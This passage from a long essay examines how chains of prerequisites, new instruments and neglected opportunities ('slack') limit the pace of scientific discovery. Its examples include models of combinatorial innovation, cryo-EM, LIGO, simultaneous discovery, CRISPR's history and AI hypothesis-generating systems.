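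If only 1% of combinations succeed, the same two goods produce an average of 0.01 new goods in the first step. It takes about 52 steps to get from two goods to three, 16 more to reach four and another six or seven to reach five. After 80 steps there are still fewer than ten goods, but within five more steps there are over ten billion.

The long plateau and the sudden rise have the same cause. Each new good roughly doubles the number of combinations, so the wait for the next good is at most about half as long as the previous wait. All the waits together therefore add up to no more than about twice the first, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. In a continuous-time version, the number of goods reaches infinity in a finite time.

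Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance to this kind of model. In one of their examples, which starts with ten goods, the number of goods explodes after 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12. When they also let goods disappear at a rate of 1% per unit of time, the number exploded in seven of ten simulated runs and fell to zero in the other three.

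Cortês and colleagues studied a version in which people mostly improve single goods and only rarely combine them. Growth is steadily exponential until combinations take over, and no one can predict from the earlier curve when the rise will come.

But the explosion depends on a fixed fraction of combinations succeeding in each step, which is unlikely because people would have to test all of them, or at least a fixed share. There are about 4.1 million ways to choose up to four goods from 100 and about 66 million ways to choose them from 200, so doubling the number of goods requires about 16 times as many tests per step. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits testing, but leave it for future work. In Weitzman's model, a limit of this kind reduced explosive growth to ordinary exponential growth.

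### Other explanations for the same curve

Koppl and colleagues argue that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as English institutions or religion. In their view, people had always tinkered with existing goods, and slow growth was bound to give way to a sudden rise eventually. With suitable settings, their model roughly reproduces world output from AD 1 to 2015.

However, the model has nine parameters, and world output over that period is a smooth curve with one sharp bend. Some of the settings are also hard to interpret. The model starts with 50 or 88 different goods in AD 1, whereas Steel and colleagues estimate that people in Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 3,000 years earlier, so *M* does not seem to measure the actual number of goods.

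Other models fit the same history. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) reports that an extremely simple model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population and economic output from AD 1 to 1973. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that innovation may instead have been slow and steady until outside changes such as mass production sped it up over a century or two.

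The TAP equation is flexible as well. It gives exponential growth if only single goods lead to new ones. If only pairs do, growth is hyperbolic, which is faster and would reach infinity on a definite date. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, choose a different form of the equation for each kind of data. They use pairs for world population and combinations of every size for milestones in the history of life. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) takes the equation's rough fit to molecules, species and tools as a sign that it describes something fundamental. A simpler explanation is that all three accelerated and the equation can produce many accelerating curves.

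A curve that fits the past well can also be a very poor forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that nearly two thousand years of population growth followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate has been falling since about 1970. Bellina and colleagues point out that the infinity comes from treating time and population as continuous, when real populations grow one person at a time.

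### Circuits that build on simpler circuits

The economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak built a model in which inventions have to work. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the inventions are logic circuits. The program usually starts with only a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. It also has a list of goals, from simple functions such as NOT to adding two 8-bit numbers.

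At each step, the program wires together up to 12 existing components at random and tests the result. It keeps a new circuit that comes closer to one of the goals than any earlier circuit, or that does the same job with fewer parts. Each circuit it keeps becomes a component for later ones.

The program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps when given a short list of goals chosen to help with addition. It was very unlikely to find one by luck, because there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs. Some runs with a longer and more varied list took over 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder.

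Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal, the full adder, from the short list. A full adder is a circuit that adds two bits and a carry from the previous column. Without it, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate goals with random functions of similar size also made the results worse.

Intermediate goals can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a circuit requires eight correct choices, each from ten options. A random search would need about 100 million attempts to find it. If the first four choices already make a useful circuit, the program can find that circuit in about 10,000 attempts, keep it, and find the other four choices in about 10,000 more.

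Going through a useful intermediate circuit takes far less searching than finding the whole circuit directly, but it adds a step to the chain. A hundred million searchers working at once might find the whole circuit in one round, while the easier route takes at least two. More research effort could therefore sometimes shorten a chain, although no realistic number of searchers could find an 8-bit adder in one round.

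The experiment shows what a random search needs to find a circuit, but an engineer who understands binary addition can design a 2-bit adder directly. Even the program sometimes found a 2-bit adder before it had finished a full adder, because partial attempts at the full adder were useful for both. The full adder still had to be on the program's list of goals.

The order of invention also varied between runs. NOT is simpler than "if A, then B", but in some runs the program found the "if" circuit first and built many later circuits from it. It used that circuit less once NOT and other simpler components became available. In those runs, the recorded chain depended partly on which circuit the program happened to find first.

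### Components that become useful later

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) is about which components to acquire first. In its example of children building Lego toys, one child picks little figures and hats, which make simple toys at once, while another picks wheels and axles, which are useless at first but later make a fire engine.

The data covered 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, 1,158 software products built from 993 tools, and 79,258 English words made from 26 letters. In the model, a component's usefulness is the number of additional products a person can make by adding it to the components they already have.

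In the full kitchen, cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801. With a third of the ingredients, chosen at random, a cook can make on average about 90 of the cocoa recipes but only about 40 of the cayenne ones. Cayenne recipes have more ingredients, 10.6 on average compared with 7.2, so a small kitchen is more likely to lack one of them.

In general, a product with *s* components needs *s* − 1 others besides the one in question. If the number of components a person has grows from *n* to *n*′, the average number of such products they can make with that component grows by a factor of about:

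(*n*′/*n*)^(*s* − 1)

Tripling the number of ingredients in a kitchen gives a cook about nine times as many three-ingredient recipes that use a given ingredient, and 243 times as many six-ingredient ones. Components of complicated products therefore become useful slowly at first and catch up later.

Fink and colleagues compared a short-sighted strategy of always acquiring the component that is most useful now with a far-sighted strategy of acquiring the one that will be most useful later. In cooking, the short-sighted strategy led by a factor of two at first, but the far-sighted one later led by the same factor. In software, the short-sighted strategy began with a tenfold lead but later fell behind. For words there was almost no difference, because the most useful letters are much the same at every stage.

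The better strategy depends on how long someone can wait for results. Fink and colleagues recommend that start-ups begin with simple products, because they need income soon, while firms that can survive a period of low income should invest in components that become useful later. A research funder who judges projects by their results after three years would tend to favor components that are useful early.

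Fink and colleagues suggest predicting a component's future usefulness from the complexity of the products it already helps to make. This works for recipes, which come from an existing book. Choosing well is harder in science, where someone deciding whether to build a new instrument has to guess at discoveries that nobody has made.

### Depth in the four models

The four models give very different pictures of depth. In the urn, every new colour has one parent, the colour whose first appearance added it. When a novelty comes up, *ν* + 1 colours one step deeper replace it among the undrawn colours. The average depth of the undrawn colours therefore rises by about (*ν* + 1)/(*νD*) with each novelty, which adds up to:

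average depth ≈ ((*ν* + 1)/*ν*) ln *D* + a constant

With *ν* = 1, increasing the number of novelties tenfold adds only 4.6 steps. But each novelty in the model has a single parent, so the model cannot represent a discovery that needs several prerequisites at once.

Under the TAP equation, the number of goods can grow explosively while depth hardly changes. In the run that went from two goods to more than 10^38, no good was more than four steps from the start, because each time step adds at most one level, as in Weitzman's model. The continuous version avoids this limit, and can reach an infinite number of goods in a finite time, only because it lets people use each new good the moment it appears.

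In Fink and colleagues' model, every product is one step from its components, and no product becomes a component of another. People can acquire components in any order, so a more complicated product needs more components but not a longer chain of steps. Ten cooks who each fetch one ingredient can start a ten-ingredient recipe as soon as one cook can start a one-ingredient recipe.

Arthur and Polak's simulation is the only one of the four in which a result has to work before others can build on it, and in which researchers can remove an intermediate goal to see what happens. Researchers could also use it to estimate necessary depth by running it many times and recording the shortest chain that led to each circuit. Arthur and Polak do not report chain lengths.

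Any such estimate would depend on the size of a step, which in their program is at most 12 components. Even supporters of the adjacent possible use the term loosely for real technology. Steel and colleagues write that the space shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century, although the one-step definition excludes it because engineers first needed a working rocket.

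## Instruments that open whole families of discoveries

A scientific instrument can lead to hundreds of discoveries, whereas most discoveries in the examples so far led to only a few others. Dutch spectacle makers produced the first telescopes in 1608, and in January 1610 Galileo saw moons of Jupiter through a telescope. By the end of 1611, observers in England, Italy and Germany had independently used telescopes to study sunspots. Both observations required a telescope, but seeing the spots did not depend on seeing the moons.

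Derek de Solla Price, who devised the citation model described earlier, discussed such equipment in a 1983 lecture called "Of Sealing Wax and String". According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*, the lecture was about the unsung craftsmen "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. A stronger claim is that discoveries tend to follow soon after the tool they need and hardly ever come before it. Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to support this claim with data.

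### Krauss's lists of discoveries

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, compiled 761 major discoveries: 533 that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, and 228 from seven general books that list the 100 greatest scientists and their discoveries. For each, he recorded the methods described in the main publication. He reports that all 761 used a "sophisticated" method or instrument. But his definition includes mathematics and statistics, so it covers even Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes, and probably almost any other modern discovery.

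In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if somebody had developed the tool recently and the discoverers were the first to apply it to their problem. He finds that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries were themselves methods or tools. He picks out ten tools that each led to at least four later prizes, from X-ray diffraction in 1912 to PCR, a way of copying DNA, in 1985. Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, Krauss (2025) traces more than 350 scientific fields to the tools that opened them.

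Krauss writes in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) that, on average, a new tool took 30 years to lead to a major discovery in the 1800s, 21 years in the first half of the twentieth century and 10 in the second half. The latest figure is 6 years.

According to *Predictable serendipity* (Krauss, 2026), even lucky accidents fit the pattern. About one major discovery in six involved a reported stroke of luck, but these discoveries usually came soon after a new tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made them. For example, Wilhelm Röntgen came across X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with a discharge tube.

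### Weaknesses in the evidence

Prize-winning discoveries are a selected sample. The lists leave out tools that led nowhere, and Krauss acknowledges that only methods good enough to publish are visible. The lists therefore cannot show how likely a new tool is to produce a discovery. The 149 prize-winning methods are 28% of the Nobel total, but without a comparable figure for ordinary research, we cannot tell whether methods are especially common among the greatest discoveries.

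The claim that discoveries rarely come before their tools is partly true by definition, since nobody can use a tool that doesn't exist yet. A real test would be to look for people who made the discovery without the tool. Chinese astronomers, for example, recorded large sunspots with the naked eye more than 1,500 years before the telescope.

The delays could have shrunk even if tools don't cause discoveries. If new tools appear twice as often, the newest tool in a typical laboratory will be about half as old, and so will the newest tool used in a typical discovery. Comparing prize-winning papers with ordinary papers from the same field and year would show whether the prize-winners used newer tools.

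The delays also depend on which version of a tool one counts from. Röntgen's discharge tube descended from the Geissler tube, a glass novelty that also led to the computer. He discovered X-rays nearly 40 years after the first Geissler tubes, but only a few years after the improved tubes of the early 1890s.

### One delay shared by many results

None of these problems changes the basic reason instruments matter, which is that many discoveries depend on them. Suppose an instrument takes ten years to develop, and 100 results each need the instrument and two more years of work. One researcher would need 210 years to do everything. With 100 teams it would take 12 years, because only the instrument's builders could make progress in the first ten, but all the teams could work at once in the last two.

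Halving the time needed to develop the instrument would bring all 100 results forward by five years, whereas halving the time needed for one result would bring only that result forward, by one year.

The parallel work also requires enough copies of the instrument. If there is only one and it can serve ten teams at a time, the 100 results take 20 years instead of two. Laboratories can buy more microscopes, but particle physicists have to share a few very large colliders.

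Instruments can also depend on earlier instruments. Krauss finds that the inventors of the ten tools he studied were generally trying to overcome the limits of an existing one. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge in 1924 because he could not learn enough about small particles with the ultramicroscope. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge did not separate proteins well enough. These tools were developed in series, though each allowed many results in parallel.

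### Cryo-electron microscopy

Cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, reveals the shapes of proteins by imaging frozen samples with a beam of electrons. Ernst Ruska had built an electron microscope by 1933, but the vacuum inside such a microscope dries out biological molecules, and the beam destroys them.

Biologists used to protect their samples by staining and drying them, as Carroni and Saibil (2016) explain in *Cryo electron microscopy to determine the structure of macromolecular complexes*. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet and colleagues, building on work by Taylor and Glaeser, found a simple way to freeze a thin layer of water so fast that it turned glassy instead of forming crystals. This ice holds the molecules in their natural shape.

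Microscopists limit damage from the beam by using few electrons, which makes each image faint. To compensate, they collect images of many copies of the same molecule at different angles. Software groups similar views, averages them and calculates the molecule's three-dimensional shape. The earliest methods of this kind came from X-ray crystallography and did not depend on rapid freezing.

The last major piece was a better camera. Helen Saibil recalls in the interview *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* that until 2013 microscopists had only photographic film or electronic cameras that converted the electrons into light. Direct electron detectors skip the conversion and record fast enough to make a movie. The speed mattered because frozen molecules move when the beam hits them, which blurs the image. According to *Progress towards an optimal specimen support for electron cryomicroscopy*, microscopists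 had known about this movement since the early days but could measure it accurately only with direct detectors. Software could then line up the frames and remove much of the blur.

The table gives rough dates for each piece, mostly from Subramaniam's *The cryo-EM revolution* (2019). The date for statistical image processing comes from *A commentary of "Cryo-EM achieves atomic resolution"*.

| Prerequisite | Roughly when it was available | Years before direct detectors |
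|---|---|---|
| Rapid freezing | Early 1980s | 30 |
| Analysis of faint images | Late 1980s | 25 |
| Cold microscopes able to show atomic detail | Late 1990s | 15 |
| Statistical image processing | Early 2000s | 10 |
| Direct electron detectors | 2013 | 0 |

Different groups improved the first four in parallel. The last column approximates their float, or spare time, but overstates it somewhat because all four kept improving after these dates. The detectors use the same general kind of silicon chip as a phone camera, but one made to survive an electron beam. More biologists in 1995 would have done little to speed up their development.

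Progress was quick once the detectors arrived. Neighbouring atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. At the end of 2013, a team in San Francisco used a direct detector to resolve details as small as 3.4 ångströms in an ion channel, a protein that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane. That was enough to trace the protein's chain. In 2020, two groups resolved another protein to about 1.2 ångströms and could see individual atoms. Researchers deposited more than 2,000 cryo-EM structures that year, as *Two Decades of Evolution of Our Understanding of the Transient Receptor Potential* reports, compared with fewer than 200 annually before the detectors.

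But the detectors were not strictly necessary for this level of detail. Subramaniam points out that researchers had published near-atomic structures about a decade before 2019, several years before direct detectors were in general use. The early successes included viruses with highly symmetrical shells. Such a shell repeats the same unit at least 60 times, so each virus provides many views of it. Most proteins had no such alternative to the detectors. *Towards Integrative and Multi-Scale Imaging with Recent Advances in Cryo-Electron Tomography* also credits two other late improvements, steadier microscopes and better electron sources.

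The bottleneck in cryo-EM has since moved to sample preparation, which *Cryo-EM Grid Preparation of Membrane Protein Samples for Single Particle Analysis* describes as poorly understood and hard to master. This still keeps researchers from getting detailed structures routinely. An even better camera would not help much if the protein falls apart before it can be frozen.

### Waiting for construction

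The detector in a cryo-EM laboratory fits on a microscope. Some other discoveries had to wait for machines several kilometres long. Peter Higgs and others predicted the Higgs boson, a particle connected with the origin of mass, in 1964. Physicists found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, in 1916. Physicists first detected them in 2015 with LIGO, a pair of American observatories that bounce laser beams along four-kilometre arms. The waits divide roughly as follows:

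| Stage | Higgs boson | Gravitational waves |
|---|---|---|
| From the prediction to early plans for the instrument | 1964–1984 (20 years) | 1916–1972 (56 years) |
| Design, prototypes and approval | 1984–1994 (10 years) | 1972–1990 (18 years) |
| Funding and building | 1994–2008 (14 years) | 1990–2002 (12 years) |
| Repairs, or a first version that was not sensitive enough | 2008–2010 (2 years) | 2002–2015 (13 years) |
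| Collecting the decisive data | 2010–2012 (2 years) | Days |

Funding and building are hard to separate. The governing board of the US National Science Foundation approved LIGO in 1990, but construction did not start until 1994. The LHC was built in an existing tunnel, but an earlier collider occupied that tunnel until 2000. A larger American collider might have found the Higgs boson first, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 because of its cost.

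Finding the Higgs boson also required a minimum period of data-taking, because the particle appears in only about one of every several billion collisions at the LHC. Detecting the gravitational wave required almost no data-taking. The signal arrived just after LIGO's operators had finished rebuilding the detectors, four days before observations officially began.

Krauss uses LIGO to illustrate the steps from a gap in existing methods to a new tool and then to a discovery. The discovery came almost immediately after the detectors were rebuilt, but the physicist Rainer Weiss had worked out the basic design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by 1972, 43 years earlier. A delay measured from the finished tool leaves out those years. The choice of starting point matters even more for the Higgs boson, which was discovered four years after the LHC started up but 83 years after Ernest Lawrence's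 first accelerator. Science can therefore be very slow even when the average gap between tools and discoveries is short, if the tools themselves take decades to develop.

An instrument with a proven design still takes time to build. Japan began funding KAGRA, an underground detector broadly similar to LIGO, in 2010. Akutsu, Ando and colleagues (2018) were still installing and testing it when they described it in *KAGRA*, three years after LIGO's first detection.

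### What AI could shorten

AI could most easily shorten the design stage. If LIGO's 18 years of design, prototypes and approval had taken two, and the later stages had taken just as long as they did, the wait from 1972 would have fallen from 43 years to 27. This is optimistic, because the physicists spent some of those 18 years building prototypes and persuading funders. A better design might also have let them skip the first, less sensitive version, although running it taught them much of what they needed to build the second.

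AI has already produced designs for this kind of instrument. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, simulated a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. Their program adjusted the parts to make the detector more sensitive to a chosen signal, such as the one from colliding neutron stars, and they simplified the resulting designs. They published more than 50 that outperformed the best human designs in simulation. Some of the layouts were unfamiliar to experts, who had to work out why they performed so well.

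So far these detectors exist only in simulation, as does an earlier human design. *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection* (Adhikari, Arai and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor to LIGO that would fit inside its existing buildings and detect events about five times as far away, which would make the volume of space it could search about 125 (5³) times as large. Since that design hasn't been built yet, producing designs faster would mostly add to the number waiting to be built. The new designs could still save time if one of them reached the same sensitivity with fewer or cheaper parts.

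Physicists have already built smaller computer-designed experiments. In 2018 a group in Vienna entangled three photons in a new way on a laboratory bench, using an optical layout based on one that a search program called MELVIN had found.

Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book, suggests that instrument design might be AI's most important contribution to science. Amodei likewise expects new tools to drive much of the progress in biology. The case is strongest for cheap instruments. Most of Krauss's ten instruments were each the work of one person with modest equipment, so better ideas could have brought them forward without much extra construction. But the newest of the ten dates from 1985, and physicists have already built many of the cheap instruments they could think of. If the important tools still to come are expensive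 like LIGO rather than cheap like PCR, AI will shorten the wait for them much less.

AI could also help scientists find tools that already exist in other fields. By 1948, medical researchers were running randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Krauss notes that economists took up the method in earnest only in the early 2000s, although they did not have to build anything to use it.

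## How long discoveries wait after their prerequisites exist

Slack is the delay between when a discovery's prerequisites all exist and when someone makes the discovery, such as the decades economists took to adopt randomised trials. Chains of dependence limit the speed of science if most discoveries follow soon after their last prerequisite. If most come decades later, the limit is a shortage of attention or talent, and more researchers could speed science up a great deal.

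Suppose each link in the 20-link chain takes five years, two of which are slack. Researchers who noticed every opportunity immediately would finish in 60 years instead of 100, without skipping any links. Because this slack is on the critical path, it delays every later discovery in the chain, unlike float in a project plan, which delays nothing.

### Inventions that came late

The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate the earliest feasible date for a wide range of inventions. Most could not have come much earlier than they did, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). An aeroplane, for example, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, which engineers had by about 1880. Powered flight was feasible by the late 1880s as a result, some 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced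 concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom fairly late. The loom is a step in the silk chain, so that chain probably took longer than it had to.

Potter's method relies on hindsight, and knowledge of the finished invention can hide an obstacle its inventors faced. On his blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford warns that claiming an invention could have come much earlier requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process, because a minor detail can hold up the invention. He adds in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (2022) that an invention needs a market. Any obstacles that Claude's analysis omitted would make the true slack even shorter than Potter's estimates. The estimates could also be too short, if the analysis considered only the route inventors took.

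### Simultaneous discovery

Simultaneous discoveries are older evidence that discoveries come soon after their prerequisites exist. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 only a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to (Roughly) Daily. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions exist.

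Two people are unlikely to make a discovery at nearly the same time if it has been possible for a long time. If each makes it at a random moment in a 50-year period, they will do so within a year of each other only about 4% of the time. Near-simultaneous discovery is easier to explain if a missing prerequisite has just become available.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. A discovery can therefore have all its prerequisites and still wait because no one is looking for it. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's proposal that every discovery is potentially a multiple, meaning one made independently by more than one person,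 so discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in the 1970s that chance could produce the same counts, building on a calculation by Derek de Solla Price. Suppose that 1,000 scientists each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a particular discovery in some period. On average one of them will make it, but the actual number varies. The probability that exactly *k* scientists make it follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur:

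*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *μ*, the average number of discoverers, is 1. The table compares the formula's results for 1,000 possible discoveries with the 264 multiples that Merton catalogued in 1961.

| Independent discoverers | Predicted number of discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

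The chance model matches most of Merton's counts, but in it nobody makes 368 of the 1,000 discoveries during the period, even though all their prerequisites exist. A long list of discoveries that several people made independently is therefore compatible with many other discoveries being possible but not made. A historical list can't show how many, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody made.

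The model does badly in the last row, where it predicts four discoveries and Merton found 17. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found more large multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts in four datasets, including Merton's list and Simonton's own collection of 1,434 cases. One explanation is that *μ* varies between discoveries. Dozens of groups may be pursuing each of a few discoveries while hardly anyone pursues the rest. Slack would then be short for the popular discoveries and long for the others.

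Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but part of their evidence is doubtful. In their largest dataset, they count papers as simultaneous discoveries if later work cites each of them in place of the same earlier paper. One of their examples is two 1953 papers on the structure of DNA, by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, which both replaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey. These papers were hardly independent, since Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the citation measure can also miss a simultaneous discovery completely if one of the papers cites the other.

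### How often scientists duplicate one another

To find out how common simultaneous discovery is, researchers need to start from all the discoveries in a field rather than a list of coincidences. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts.

Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where scientists deposit almost every new protein structure in a shared data bank, usually in confidence before they publish. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on the same problem without knowing each other's results. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a similar rate of about 2.5% over a whole project.

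Michaël Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers for pairs that later authors habitually cite together for the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs, many of them published back to back in the same journal. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that the method depends on scientists' willingness to share credit, which patent law does not allow. It misses teams that gave up after someone else published and papers with few citations, so simultaneous discoveries must be more common than his count implies.

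New Things Under the Sun assumes that if one scientist abandons an idea, the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then between 54% and 67%, which suggests that ordinary ideas can wait for decades. This probably overstates the wait, because scientists avoid problems that a rival is already working on and might take them up if the rival stopped. The rate is also an average that varies widely between ideas, since simultaneous discovery is more common for ideas that people expect to be important.

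The Cold War provides a more direct example of slack. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. When contact with the Soviet Union improved, he found that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians lacked only the ideas, since the work required no new instrument.

The discoveries most likely to hold up a long chain are those whose importance nobody recognises in advance, because they don't attract the many teams that work on a famous bottleneck. An odd pattern in bacterial DNA, for example, may have only one team studying it.

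### Was CRISPR 25 years late?

CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Its protein, Cas9, cuts DNA at the place that matches a strand of RNA. Amodei offers CRISPR as an example of how much faster discoveries could come, because biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

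In 1987, however, researchers had only a short DNA sequence that repeated several times in one bacterium, with different "spacer" sequences between the repeats. Nobody knew that it was part of an immune system. The table lists the main findings that followed, with dates from the Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline* and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020).

| Published | Finding | Did editing with Cas9 require it? |
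|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Repeats in one bacterium | Only as a clue |
| 1993–2002 | Similar repeats in many microbes, with particular genes beside them | The genes, yes |
| 2005 | Spacers match the DNA of viruses | Probably, as the clue to what the system does |
| 2007 | Bacteria become immune to a virus by adding a matching spacer | Probably not, though it drew people to the problem |
| 2008 | RNA copied from the spacers guides the system, and its target is DNA | Yes, though the experiments used other types of CRISPR |
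| 2010 | Cas9 cuts DNA at a predictable point | Yes |
| 2011 | A second RNA, tracrRNA, is part of the system | Yes, because purified Cas9 did not cut without it |
| 2012 | Cas9 cuts any chosen DNA in a test tube, and the two RNAs work when joined into one | The joined RNA was only a simplification |
| 2013 | Cas9 edits genes in human and mouse cells | – |

The longest gap, from 1987 to 2005, was mostly due to a lack of data. Lander, in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, writes that the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared spacers with all known DNA sequences and found nothing. He tried again in August 2003, after the databases had grown, and worked through 4,500 spacers in a week. Only 88 resembled a known sequence, but two-thirds of these matched viruses or other invading DNA. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* also attributes the long mystery to missing sequence data.

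Simultaneous discovery supports this explanation. Two French groups independently published similar findings in 2005, and a scientist at a maker of yogurt cultures had noticed the connection by late 2004. Including Mojica's, four groups would be unlikely to see the same pattern within about two years if the data had been sufficient since 1990. The discovery might still have been possible some years earlier, because nobody knows exactly when the databases became large enough. With a tenth as many matches, Mojica would have had about nine, which might have been enough to suggest the pattern.

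More of the avoidable delay probably came later. Journals took 18 months to publish Mojica's result. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer predicted that CRISPR could cut chosen DNA outside bacteria, but no one had yet discovered tracrRNA, a part of the CRISPR system. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel found it unintentionally while cataloguing a bacterium's RNA with a new sequencing method. It was the third most abundant kind of RNA in the bacterium, so someone searching for it with older methods might have found it sooner.

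After that, progress was quick. In 2012, two groups independently made Cas9 cut chosen DNA in a test tube. In January 2013, groups at Harvard and MIT reported editing DNA in human cells in the same issue of *Science*.

A rough estimate of the slack starts from Mojica's search in August 2003. Suppose four steps had to follow in sequence: confirming what the system does, identifying its parts, making them cut chosen DNA, and getting them to work in human cells. At a year per step, biologists would have been editing human cells by August 2007. At 18 months per step, about how long Feng Zhang's group spent on the human cells, they would have done it by August 2009. The slack after 2003 was then three and a half to five and a half years. Earlier missed opportunities add a few years, for a total of perhaps five to ten, well short of 25 years.

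Lander's history is not a neutral source. He led the Broad Institute, Zhang's employer, which was in a patent dispute over CRISPR. Vence reported in *The Scientist* that Lander's article did not disclose this. But the dispute is mainly about credit, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded the Nobel Prize to Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, puts the main findings in the same order as Lander does.

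Other routes might also have avoided some of the steps. Zhang and colleagues later found a CRISPR protein that cuts DNA without tracrRNA. Gene editing did not need CRISPR, either. By 2005 another group had corrected a disease mutation in human cells using zinc-finger nucleases, which are engineered proteins that cut DNA. But each new target required a new protein, which was slow and difficult to make, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA.

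### Published findings that nobody has joined

Mojica made his discovery by comparing two sets of sequences that others could also have compared. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings but nobody has drawn.

His best-known case, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Some papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that narrowed too easily. Others reported that fish oil reduced all three. The two groups rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that suggested fish oil as a treatment. In a controlled trial of 32 patients in 1989, DiGiacomo and colleagues found that fish oil helped people tolerate cold for longer if they had Raynaud's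 on its own, but not if another disease had caused it.

Swanson reasoned that if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. But ten thousand substances and ten thousand diseases make 100 million pairs, so the difficulty is in testing candidates rather than finding them, as in Weitzman's model.

Language models can read more papers than Swanson could and can rank the candidates. In February 2025 Google described the AI co-scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes and criticises hypotheses. Gary Peltz of Stanford asked it for ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. It suggested three types of drug, and Peltz chose two other targets himself. In miniature livers grown from human cells, two of the system's three suggestions reduced scarring, while neither of Peltz's did. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which American regulators had approved for cancer in 2006.

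Five candidates are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. The connection also may not have been new. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs' effects on scarring were already well established. If so, the system found a neglected treatment rather than an undiscovered connection.

Robin, a system that the research organisation FutureHouse described in May 2025, covered more of the research cycle. It looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People ran the experiments, Robin analysed the results, and it then suggested further drugs. One of these, ripasudil, made cultured eye cells take up about 7.5 times as much material as untreated ones. Doctors in Japan had been using ripasudil for glaucoma, another eye disease,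 since 2014. Only a clinical trial can show whether it also works in patients with macular degeneration. If it does, up to 11 years of the delay was slack.

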